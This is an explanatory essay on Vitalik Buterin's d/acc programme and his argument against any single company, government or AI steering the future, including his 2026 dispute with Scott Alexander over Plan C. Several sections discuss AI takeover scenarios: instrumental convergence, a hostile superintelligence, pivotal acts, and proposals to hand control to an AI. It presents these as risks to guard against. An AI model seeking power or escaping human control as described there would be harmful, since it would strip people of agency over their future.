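# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc: the case for many centres of power over one planner of the future

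## The 2023 essay and what d/acc means

d/acc is a programme for choosing which technologies to build first. Its author, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, wants people to speed up technologies that protect them, such as faster vaccines or more secure software, and to prefer those that do not hand more power to a central authority. The "acc" is short for acceleration. The "d" stands for several words at once: defence, decentralisation, democracy, differential. Behind the programme lies a political conviction, that no company, government or AI should gain the power to steer humanity's future alone.

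Buterin, born in Russia in 1994 and raised in Canada, proposed Ethereum in 2013 and launched it with several co-founders in 2015. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers keep jointly, and people can use it to run programs as well as send money. No company operates it, and the Ethereum Foundation describes it as a system that "does not rely on any special authority for its operation or security".

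### The quarrel of autumn 2023

Buterin joined a debate about technology when he published *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023. Six weeks earlier, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that more technology can solve any material problem. He attributes this to what he calls, after the philosopher Nick Land, the techno-capital machine. Markets reward invention, invention lowers prices, lower prices free up money for new wants, and entrepreneurs invent again to meet them. Andreessen argues that nobody needs to direct this loop and that nobody could, because buyers and sellers hold the relevant knowledge and it never reaches a planner. He concludes that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". His list of enemies,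 which he insists are ideas and not people, includes existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and the Precautionary Principle.

Andreessen's "patron saints" begin with two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technological progress in general to go faster. One of them is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google and who posted as Beff Jezos. His argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he signed as beff, starts from thermodynamics. He says matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use more energy, and that this tendency produced life, then intelligence, then capitalism, which he sees as a kind of mind that moves resources to wherever they do most for the growth of civilisation. He concludes that the right policy is to keep variety high and let competition select. In his view, regulators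 fail because they act on crude models of a chaotic system with partial information, and because corruption at the top of a hierarchy spoils everything below it.

Buterin could agree with that last point. He also shares much of the movement's impatience. He thinks the American drug regulator is far too slow, and cites the delays to Covid tests and malaria vaccines. His first reservation concerns weapons. He objects that cheering on new military technology because America builds it and America is good means betting everything on one country's morals and success, now and in the future. Buterin nonetheless calls d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc. This seems too generous, because he and beff disagree about goals as well as methods. While beff professes no particular allegiance to biological life and expects intelligence to leave it behind to reach the stars, Buterin wants human beings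 to keep real agency over the world.

Buterin also worried about the other side of the quarrel, the AI-safety researchers. They feared that companies would build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, and lose control of it. Buterin took the fear seriously, and in 2021 he had given about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks. But he objected to the proposed remedies because he saw "far too many plans to save the world" that involved giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping for the best. The OpenAI board's failed attempt that month to fire its chief executive was a recent example.

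### Progress, and who chooses its direction

Buterin first explains why he considers himself an optimist. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy in rich and poor countries over the last century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but they are much smaller than the long rise from better food, sanitation and medicine. If biotechnology advances over the next 75 years as computers did over the last 75, he expects gains that would now sound utopian. He also criticises past calls for limits, writing that the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India. He therefore thinks delay harms people, and because industries depend on one another, he is uneasy about slowing even one of them.

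The chart is good evidence that a century of progress outweighed a century of disasters, but weaker evidence about any particular future invention, and Buterin does not use it to make claims about one. He then argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. An opponent of technology sees safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while an accelerationist sees danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths forward, some good and some bad. He argues that the world puts too much effort into some kinds of technology and too little into others, and that "maximize profit" will not correct the imbalance by itself.

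His examples are environmental. The Great Smog choked London in 1952. Pollution there had been even worse in the late nineteenth century, when people lived with it, and it has fallen steeply since. Buterin saw the end of a similar change in China. In 2014 the smog there was bad enough, by one estimate, to take more than five years off people's lives, but by 2020 the air often seemed as clean as in many Western cities. The ozone layer has been recovering for decades because governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol, to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. Buterin concludes from these cases that the next version of a civilisation's technology fixes the problems caused by the last, but only if people set out to make it do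 so.

Buterin uses "intentional action" to mean public argument and culture that shape what scientists, philanthropists, businesses and governments each decide to do, rather than a master plan. Andreessen reads the environmental record differently. He argues that rich, inventive societies clean up after themselves, and he cites the Soviet Union's ruin of the Aral Sea as an example of what happens without markets. Smog does not settle the disagreement, because growth and clean-air rules arrived together in both countries. The ozone layer is better evidence for Buterin. A family gains almost nothing from its own choice to buy a refrigerator that does not damage the ozone layer, so price signals alone had little chance of saving it.

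The Montreal Protocol is also an awkward example for Buterin because it worked largely through prohibitions that states agreed on and enforced. Anyone who takes it as a model accepts that steering technology sometimes requires someone with the authority to stop something.

### Why AI is different

Buterin thinks AI is a new type of mind that is quickly gaining intelligence and could overtake human faculties and become the dominant species on the planet. He puts it in a much smaller class than most inventions, alongside the origin of life, multicellular organisms overtaking single cells, humans overtaking monkeys, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. In his view, most people who dismiss the dangers of AI group it with the printing press, the aeroplane and social media, which upset societies and hurt many people, but about which the pessimists have on balance been wrong.

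The worst outcome is extinction. Climate change, a nuclear war or an engineered plague would leave islands of civilisation to rebuild from, but a hostile superintelligence might leave nobody. The reasoning rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that a very capable system can pursue almost any goal better with more resources and fewer threats to its own operation. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are a threat. The system's makers could try to give it the goal of loving and protecting people, but nobody knows how to make that goal hold up in situations they did not foresee. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 to 10% on average. He concedes that the whole argument is a speculative story with many steps, and asks only that people worry "at least a little bit".

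This modest request matters more than it seems to, because it breaks the pattern he found in smog and ozone, where there was time for a second attempt. With a technology that could kill or permanently subdue its makers, there may be no second attempt. Humanity could lose that chance even without going extinct. Buterin also fears that AI will let a tiny elite watch and control everybody, leaving opponents of a regime nowhere to regroup, and that humans who survive alongside superintelligence will live as its pets.

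Three years later, Buterin's argument now began with the pace of AI. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) writes that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. He says he has medium confidence in his views about where this leads, and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy".

### The two tests

Buterin gave the clearest definition of d/acc thirteen months after he introduced the name. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) asks people to build technologies that shift the offence-defence balance toward defence, without relying on more power for central authorities. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect against attack, given the technology available. Attack here includes hacking and fraud as well as war, and Buterin also counts protection against natural threats such as viruses as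 defence.

So a technology has to pass two tests. It must help protection more than attack, and it must do so without giving a centre more power.

Buterin imagines a pocket-sized air tester in the year 2042, as a new virus reaches a city. After a software update, the device can detect the virus from a single breath or from fifteen minutes of indoor air. People put on a mask if their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Only about 60% of them bother, but with good air filtering already in place, this is enough to make the outbreak shrink. The tester easily passes the first test because it is hard to hurt anyone with it. It passes the second because its owner reads the result and decides what to do. Many thousands of devices also pool their readings, which could have given a central body a role, but Buterin uses cryptography to prevent this. Zero-knowledge proofs let a person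 prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and differential privacy adds enough noise to shared data to hide any one contributor. The scenario is fiction and Buterin made up the 60% figure, so it illustrates the tests but doesn't show that such a system would work.

A government could pursue the same safety through surveillance. In Buterin's extreme thought experiment, everybody must wear a "freedom tag" that uploads sound and video all day for machines to interpret. Such a tag might well stop a pandemic, or a terrorist with a home laboratory, so it could pass the first test. It fails the second completely, because whoever reads the feed has power over everyone who wears one. A medieval castle has much the same problem, since it defends well but is controlled by a lord. Buterin also rejects the idea that central authorities can be relied on for safety. He notes that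 during Covid the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that research funded by several governments may have been the source of the pandemic. The origin remains in dispute.

Buterin sees the two tests as connected. Small, free communities can survive without a protector where defence is easy, but where attack is easy he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He therefore thinks decentralisers who ignore defence will fail by their own standards. They may escape the dictator they fear, but in a world that favours attack, someone will eventually offer protection and stay in power permanently. If people keep defence and decentralisation but give up on acceleration, he thinks whoever cheats most will get ahead unless a totalitarian power enforces the halt. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear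 non-proliferation, but doubts that it can work forever.

The first test is harder to apply than the air tester suggests. Buterin admits that the sorting will be imperfect, since nuclear weapons favour attack while nuclear power is roughly neutral, and a technology's role can change over time. He replies that "freedom" and "equality" are blurred at the edges too, and people still find them worth defending. That is fair up to a point, but blurred edges are a bigger problem in some fields than in others. A program that finds flaws in software can be used to repair them or to break in, so its effect depends on who has it first.

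### What he borrowed and what he added

Buterin credits the first test to differential technology development, which means choosing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. He traces the idea to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and cites a 2022 account by University of Oxford researchers. He presents d/acc to effective altruists as a rebranding of the idea with more stress on liberal and democratic values.

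The change is larger than "more stress" suggests. A single authority could put technologies in a good order, and a world government could do so very thoroughly. Buterin's second test excludes that. He also addresses a different audience, developers. He complains that AI-safety advocates mostly tell them to stop, while e/acc supporters tell them they are already heroes. He wants to tell them to build, even for profit, but to choose what they build much more carefully.

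The older idea of putting protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones can mean speeding up the former or slowing down the latter, and Buterin's 2023 essay was nearly all about speeding up. Critics in AI safety pointed out that if superintelligence is only a few years away, the protective technologies will not be ready in time. Buterin called this the most compelling objection he had received, and admitted that he had offered only "vague appeals" against building risky forms of superintelligence. His answer included rules on legal liability and, as a stronger measure, a soft pause, meaning the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

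### The vocabulary of the dispute

Three related terms describe what Buterin fears most. A singleton is a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, human or AI, that no rival can check. Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a regime, that nobody inside or outside it can change any longer. In centralised optimisation, one actor chooses a goal for the future and arranges the world to achieve it, which could lead to either a singleton or lock-in.

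Pluralism is the opposing view that many independent actors and ways of life should persist and that none should impose its plan on all. The economist Glen Weyl and the Taiwanese technologist Audrey Tang developed Plurality, with a capital P, as a more specific programme for cooperation across difference. Some pluralists hope for polytheistic AI, a world with many advanced AIs of comparable strength that check one another. Others trust diffusion, the spread of knowledge and control from leaders to those behind them. One means of diffusion is open weights, where a developer releases a model's learned parameters so that others can run and modify the model themselves. Otherness is the standing of beings, cultures or nature that differ from us and are not ours to remake.

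In the 2026 dispute, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist whom Buterin has admired since his teens, wrote against SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). This is the advice that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should quit and say so publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, stresses that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Alexander also wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, in which safety-minded companies stay ahead of their rivals and use that lead to make AI safe. Buterin sees Plan C as a politer version of racing to dominate.

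### The main texts

- 27 November 2023: *My techno-optimism* introduces d/acc and the case for treating AI as an exception.
- 5 January 2025: *d/acc: one year later* has the two-part definition and Buterin's reply to critics who expect superintelligence soon.
- December 2025: "Balance of power" is about keeping any one actor from growing too strong, with diffusion as a main remedy.
- 28 November 2026: *Contra Scott on SURA* contains his case against Plan C.

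## Why Buterin opposes any single actor steering the future

Buterin opposes any single actor steering the future, whether or not that actor is malicious. In 2023 he argued that AI removes old limits on what a ruler can do, and that people do not trust anyone with the resulting power. In 2026 he added a moral argument, directed partly at someone he admires, that good intentions do not entitle anyone to take that power.

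### The distant emperor

Buterin reads the Chinese proverb "The sky is high, the emperor is far away" as a fact about large empires. The ruler could not be everywhere or watch everything, and had to leave the work to local officials, who carried out orders loosely. This left people some freedom. Buterin concedes that it also allowed some oppression, since local strongmen could rob people with no higher power to stop them. But it limited the harm a bad emperor could do.

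Buterin thinks the totalitarian empires of the 1940s arose partly because modern transport had brought remote provinces within reach, so distance protected people much less. He expects AI to weaken another protection, the limit on how many people a government can watch. Authoritarian governments can already let a protest go ahead, identify the participants afterwards and go after them quietly. In 2023, OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools will let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

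The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's customers want its service and a tyrant's subjects try to hide. But in both cases, each employee can deal with many more people once machines do the reading and sorting. Secret police used to be severely limited by how many people each employee could handle. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff, and many more informers, for a population of 16 million.

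A ruler also depends on people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. Buterin notes that individuals working within the state have prevented nuclear wars, allowed the Berlin Wall to open and saved lives during the Holocaust. The pseudonymous writer 0xAlpha, whom he quotes, adds that leaders have to justify a war to those who will fight it, and that even Hitler spent years persuading the Germans. A ruler with a robot army would not have to persuade its soldiers, and they could not refuse orders. Buterin imagines a dictator who gets drunk at 10 pm, gets angry about insults on Twitter at 11, and sends a robotic invasion force across the border before midnight.

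People's refusal to obey orders was never a dependable protection. Far more people took part in the Holocaust than obstructed it, and 0xAlpha concedes that the need for an excuse is a weak constraint. Refusal mattered most where one person's judgement could decide the outcome, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. So Buterin has a good case against fully automated forces even if most soldiers usually obey.

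Buterin goes further and says that if opponents have nowhere left to regroup, a totalitarian regime might keep enough control over the world to stay in power forever. Surveillance and robot soldiers are not quite enough to support that conclusion. Dictatorships have also ended because the dictator died and the heirs quarrelled, or because a foreign army invaded. A regime with perfect control at home would still have rivals abroad, possibly with robot armies of their own. To be safe from them, it would have to become a singleton, which is why plans to create a singleton in the name of safety worry Buterin so much.

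### A monopoly that few people want

One proposal of that kind was the multinational AGI consortium, or MAGIC, a joint international project to build the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can. Buterin reasons that if the consortium created superintelligence, it would have a natural path to becoming a minimal world government. Others proposed a "pivotal act", in which the builders have their AI take a single action that leaves humans in charge of a world where protection is easier than attack. That world is close to the goal of d/acc, but one group would choose the act on behalf of everybody else.

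Buterin's practical objection to both is that people do not seem to trust any specific institution with so much power. In November 2023 he ran nine polls across three social media platforms, asking whether people would rather let one entity monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. The proposed monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

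Buterin admits that each poll was small, but says the uniformity of the results makes up for it. It does so less than he thinks, because all nine polls can share the same bias. He co-founded a system designed to work without a central authority, so his followers probably dislike monopolies more than most people do, and they would bring that dislike to every platform.

The question also left out how a delay would be enforced. Buterin writes later in the same essay that only a powerful world government could find and stop every small group experimenting on its own chips. A ten-year delay for everyone might therefore need an authority almost as strong as the monopolist his respondents rejected. The essay *Alignment to Evil* raises a similar worry about shutting down work on superintelligence. Governments would probably set the terms of the shutdown, and authoritarians could capture whatever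 project those governments created to use the extra time.

The polls do suggest a problem of consent, and there is more recent support for this. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, writes that handing ultimate control to an all-powerful AI is a mainstream idea among effective altruists and extremely unpopular with the general public. Buterin was asking a different question, but in both cases the people making the plans want something that the people affected do not. Buterin thought this explained the resistance to licensing schemes, which reduce the number of developers and so look like a route to monopoly. He wondered whether an outright ban on the most advanced research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, would be more popular if governments also required developers to open-source the models that remained legal.

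In the same month, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company had put this non-profit board in charge of a profit-seeking business so that somebody could intervene if the business endangered the world. The board relied on secret information and would not explain its reasons until employees threatened to leave en masse. Altman soon returned. Buterin saw this as an abject failure of a well-meant design, because the structure gave key decisions to a handful of people who answered to nobody.

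The affair also supports his point about obedience. The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but it had to reverse the decision because the staff would not cooperate and threatened to quit. If AI had been doing the company's research, the board could have ignored the threat. But the power to refuse does not always favour the weaker party, and Buterin notes with some amusement that the employees used it to bring back a billionaire.

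His reservation about American weapons has the same root, since every later government will inherit them.

### Methods that are good if everyone uses them

Buterin's objection goes beyond distrust and would apply even to a competent and sincere candidate. In his reply to Scott Alexander, he argues that sincerity is not enough, and that people should treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He connects this rule with the Golden Rule and with Kant, and says he learned it from Alexander's essays of the 2010s.

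One of those essays, "Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons", distinguishes symmetric from asymmetric weapons for winning a dispute. Symmetric weapons, such as violence and rhetoric, work equally well for anybody. Bad people's punches hit as hard as good people's, and Martin Luther King and Hitler could both move a crowd. Someone who uses only symmetric weapons can at best hope "to win by coincidence". Asymmetric weapons work better for whoever is right. Alexander's example is logical debate, which in good conditions favours the side with the better evidence.

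Buterin builds on this with what he calls a second level of morality, which is that people also do great harm in the service of unselfish ideals, as Catholics and Protestants did in their holy wars. Children learn a simpler view, in which evil means putting selfish goals above other people's welfare. He also cites the Bitcoin block size war, a dispute in the 2010s over how many transactions the network should handle. He quotes a Chinese podcast that describes it as a tragedy in which two right things collide and one must die for the other to survive. If the average human conflict is like that, a person who shows no mercy because they sincerely believe they are right starts to look much like a selfish one.

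A podcast's introduction is weak evidence about the average conflict, and Buterin offers the idea only as a "what if". His argument needs only the weaker premise that people in a conflict often cannot tell which kind it is. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a short account of the factions in AI safety, describes people who want status and persuade themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. If this account, which is oversimplified by its own description, is even partly right, people cannot rely on the feeling that they mean well, and a rule against ruthless methods protects them from their own mistakes. However, such restraint also helps an opponent who really is in the wrong.

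### Plan C and nationalist racing

Buterin thinks Plan C is the exact opposite of these ideals. As he summarizes it, when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the companies that take alignment seriously (the work of making an AI's goals match human values) agree to pause among themselves, though only one of them may be left in front. They then use their lead to make a single AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up.

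He compares this with a post by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, which he finds openly domineering and jingoistic. He grants that Alexander's tone is quite different, careful and reluctant, but says the two plans are functionally "basically the exact same thing". In both, powerful AI is dangerous, and we are the good guys, so we have to build it before the bad guys do.

The comparison is right up to the critical moment. Until then, a government or laboratory in another country sees an American company racing ahead and asking for trust, and the reason for the race makes little difference to it. After that moment the plans diverge, because Plan C has the leaders stop and use their advantage to work on safety. The comparison is therefore an unfair account of what Alexander wants, but a better one of how Plan C looks to rivals who cannot check the promise to stop. Their reaction helps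 determine whether there is a race at all.

Buterin criticizes a shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he contrasts older ideals in technology, such as open-source software and internet protocols that anyone could use without permission, with today's debates about which companies, countries or elites should be in control. He also complains that plans for sharing the wealth from AI could mostly benefit citizens of an AI company's home country and leave everyone else without a legally binding claim.

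The universal rule is most concrete when several companies adopt Plan C at once. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports the argument that each company might then treat faster work or weaker safeguards elsewhere as a threat, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. To stay ahead, companies would have reason to become more secretive and to trust fewer and fewer others. A plan that depends on one responsible leader turns into an arms race when others copy it. The plan is also a largely symmetric weapon, in Alexander's sense, because money and computing power help a reckless company as much as a careful one. It may even favour reckless companies, since they spend less time on safety.

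### Alexander's defence

Buterin's summary of Plan C leaves out where Alexander ranks it among his preferences. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Pace (2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies negotiate among themselves. He accepts Buterin's warning that these companies may fail to reach an agreement, but he rejects the idea that the better side should surrender if it tries hard for a bargain and fails.

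The first choice has much in common with Buterin's own hopes. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, describes one version, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Such a world would have many centres of power. The second choice is closer to what Buterin attacks. The blogger Mowshowitz explains that Alexander counts everything short of working for a global pause as Plan C, so a pause among a few companies is part of the fallback. Buterin includes that pause in his summary, so Alexander cannot fairly say that Buterin ignored it.

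Buterin is less exact about SURA. He treats it as advice to individuals, so he is defending something much milder than what Alexander attacked. Under Alexander's definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, safety-minded companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and employees must quit even if they work on alignment. Under the same definition, countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others race on, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

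Alexander's objections also hardly apply to some kinds of pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its research on making AI more capable, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. This is far from surrender, since the company risks only part of its lead and keeps its people. Irving also doubts that "we will pause if you do" is an easier promise to obtain than a plain pause, because keeping it would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which he says companies seldom do.

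Alexander defends his position with analogies. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He hates war, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would welcome a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, but does not think any country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, so that bad people do not dominate it.

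Pace answers with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has just stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competitor's and slightly better at safety, and Pace asks whether an employee should stay.

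The two sets of analogies differ over what happens if the better side wins. Ukraine's victory would not endanger Ukrainians, but a superintelligence could kill everyone even if a careful company built it. On this point Pace's comparisons are closer to the situation with AI. But in his Mexico example, the government is strong enough to arrest both militias, and Alexander is asking what to do if no such government appears. The doomsday company example doesn't have this problem, because an employee can quit without anyone's help. Whether the employee should quit then depends heavily on how much safer the better company really is.

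Buterin's universal rule does not decide the dispute by itself, because either policy would work if every company followed it. There would be no race if they all stopped unilaterally, and if they all sincerely sought a mutual pause first, as Alexander wants, they would get one and never need Plan C. It is harder to tell whether preparing Plan C makes a mutual pause less likely. A company that widens its lead gives its rivals a reason to speed up, and Buterin can fairly object that a fallback pursued at full speed is no longer held in reserve. Alexander worries instead that SURA would wreck Plan C in order to improve the odds of a global pause. Mowshowitz thinks this trade-off is often exaggerated and expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure. He concedes what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably will not happen,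 so many of the futures that go well will have come through something like Plan C.

Plan C also needs a lead large enough to be useful. Decker (2026) supports Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that careful monitoring and delays take money and time, and that only companies ahead of the rest can manage them. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post; Decker says his views are independent of it.) The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the AI company Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it will race to the most capable AI it can control, pause for alignment research and then gamble on a pivotal act, the same idea that troubled Buterin in 2023. These are an outsider's inferences, but if the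 estimate of the lead is roughly right, Plan C would concentrate a great deal of power in return for a few weeks of safety work. Alexander's case would be much stronger if the lead were a year or two.

Rejecting Plan C leaves Buterin with a problem, because it does not stop others from racing. If the careful companies withdraw and the others continue, a single, less careful actor may still end up in control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the alternatives to letting AIs take charge are either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence at all. Buterin wants defences and oversight to be spread so widely that no single winner can emerge, and he has to show that this arrangement would hold.

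## How defensive technology and diffusion are meant to keep power spread

Buterin relies on two mechanisms to prevent a single winner. Small groups can stay independent without a protector where defence is easy, and the strongest actor cannot get far ahead where knowledge spreads quickly. His 2023 essay is mostly about defence, and he worked out the argument about spreading knowledge two years later, in "Balance of power".

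### Mountains, islands and the steppe

Switzerland is Buterin's main example of a place that is easy to defend. Its cantons hold much of the power, voters settle major questions by referendum, and many Swiss do not know who their president is. He credits the country's survival partly to good political strategy and partly to its mountains. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia. The anthropologist James C. Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* that people there escaped the lowland states for centuries because armies and tax collectors could not easily follow them uphill. The sea gave island states similar protection. Buterin thinks people do best where trade is easy and invasion is hard. The Mongolian steppe has no such barriers to cavalry, so people there had to conquer their neighbours or be conquered by them.

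Geography explains less than these examples suggest. Afghanistan is mountainous but has seldom had a liberal government, and Britain, protected by the Channel, used its navy to conquer other countries. Easy defence probably does more to help free societies survive than to create them. Scott also ends his history of Zomia around 1950, when roads, railways and aircraft let states reach the hills. This supports Buterin's view that technology can change the terrain, though the change can be for the worse.

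Buterin also prefers defence because of a failed experiment. While advising Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that funds public projects on Ethereum according to how many people donate to them, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many users hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much better at rewarding than at punishing, which is why even democratic organisations often leave punishment to a board. Defence reduces the need for punishment, since secure software, for example, leaves fewer hackers to catch and so less need for anyone with the power to catch them.

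### Four fields of defence

For physical defence, Buterin favours resilient infrastructure over missile shields, because he expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than blast and radiation. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia invaded. It does well on his first test but badly on his second, because one company runs it. In 2022 its owner, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Solar panels and batteries, which Buterin added in 2025, fit better because households can own them.

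Buterin favours clean indoor air as a biological defence. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light work against viruses that nobody has identified yet and are nearly useless as weapons. A school can install them without waiting for a health ministry.

Buterin cites cryptocurrency as evidence that cyber-defence can work. Anonymous thieves could take hundreds of billions of dollars by breaking into people's wallets, yet most of the money has stayed safe for over a decade. One protection is a wallet that needs several keys, so a thief with only one gets nothing. But in February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet worked this way, by tampering with the web page where its staff approved transfers.

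Buterin treats information as a separate field because people often disagree about who the attacker is. He praises Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on the social network X only if users who usually disagree find it helpful. No editor decides what is true, and anyone can download the data and check the result. But the notes often appear after most readers have seen the post, and X's owner could switch the system off.

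In his 2025 essay, Buterin considers what happens if people drop one part of the programme. Some enthusiasts for decentralised AI ignore defence, and a few call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". He thinks they have no good answer to the possibility that humans as a whole lose power to AIs. Dropping decentralisation can do harm even without going as far as the "freedom tag". Buterin's milder example is biotechnology companies that resist public scrutiny of foods and vaccines, and he blames coercive Covid rules for a political backlash that may last decades. Dropping acceleration has sometimes worked, and he thinks European food is healthier than American food partly for this reason.

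### Why leads grow, and what shrinks them

Even when defence is easy, one actor can still outgrow everyone else, and "Balance of power" addresses this problem. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, Buterin identifies three forces whose benefits people want and whose strength they fear: the state, corporations and an uncontrolled civil society. He argues that returns to scale favour whichever actor is already largest, because twice the resources can produce more than twice the progress.

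In a made-up example, using a formula that is not Buterin's, an actor with resources R gains 0.1 × R^1.5 in a year. One actor starts with 2 and another with 1. The leader gains 0.28 and reaches 2.28, while the laggard gains 0.10 and reaches 1.10. The leader's resources have grown from 2 times the laggard's to about 2.08 times.

Buterin thinks two things have historically kept such leads in check. The first is that large organisations waste effort on internal conflicts and slow communication, which would lower the exponent in the example. At an exponent of exactly 1, both actors would grow by 10% and the ratio would stay at 2. The second is diffusion, as workers take their skills to new jobs, poorer countries learn by trading with richer ones, and competitors take products apart to see how they work. With the original exponent, if the laggard also gains a tenth of the initial gap through diffusion,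 it reaches 1.20 and the ratio falls to 1.90.

A rate of copying that stops the leader from pulling ahead when growth is slow can be too low when growth is faster. If the actors start with 20 and 10 instead, the formula takes them to 28.94 and 13.16. Copying a tenth of the gap brings the laggard to 14.16, but the ratio still rises to 2.04. To keep it at 2, the laggard would have to copy about 13% of the gap in a year, compared with about 4% when both actors were small. The exact figures depend on an invented formula, but in general, if AI speeds up growth, diffusion has to speed up too to keep the ratio from rising.

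Buterin fears that both checks are weakening. Automation lets a large organisation run with fewer people and so with less internal friction. Proprietary technology lets people use a product without being able to study or change it, so control stays with its owner.

Buterin's remedies are meant to spread control. Copyleft licences let anyone copy and alter a program as long as they release their own version on the same terms. Governments can ban contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, or require common standards, as the European Union did with USB-C chargers. He also recommends adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for making a product that works with a company's existing product without its permission. Examples include an independent app for reading a social network and a cheap ink cartridge for a brand-name printer. His newest idea is a tax on proprietary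 technology, modelled on the EU's carbon border levy. The tax would fall to zero for companies that share what they know.

Most of these policies for spreading technology need a state to enforce them, and the state is one of the powers Buterin wants to limit. A tax based on how "proprietary" each product is would give the tax office a lot of discretion. It would also reward a company for publishing something dangerous.

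Technology that nobody controls is hard to charge for, so somebody has to fund it. Buterin has worked on quadratic funding, in which a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. This favours broad support over wealth. A project that gets $1 from each of a hundred people receives $10,000 in total if the matching fund is large enough, while a project that gets $100 from one person receives no match. Buterin accepts the criticism that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest, in which well-known apps win and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. In his later scheme, deep funding, jurors answer smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other cases.

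### Would many AIs stay in balance?

Some accelerationists expect polytheistic AI to keep power balanced in the same way. But in 2023 Buterin, citing Ethereum, called it an inherently unstable equilibrium.

Computers on the Ethereum network run one of several programs, called clients, that follow the same rules. If most computers ran the same client, a bug in it could disrupt the whole network. One client, Prysm, once had a share above 70%, which fell below 45% only because a campaign persuaded operators to switch. Buterin stresses that the market did not do this by itself.

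The campaign also had advantages that an AI version would lack. Operators could switch easily, and Ethereum penalises them more heavily when many machines fail together, so they had a selfish reason to avoid the most popular client. Customers of the leading AI company have no such reason, and will usually want the best model. Buterin adds that once AIs are stronger than people, no outside force will be left to restore the balance.

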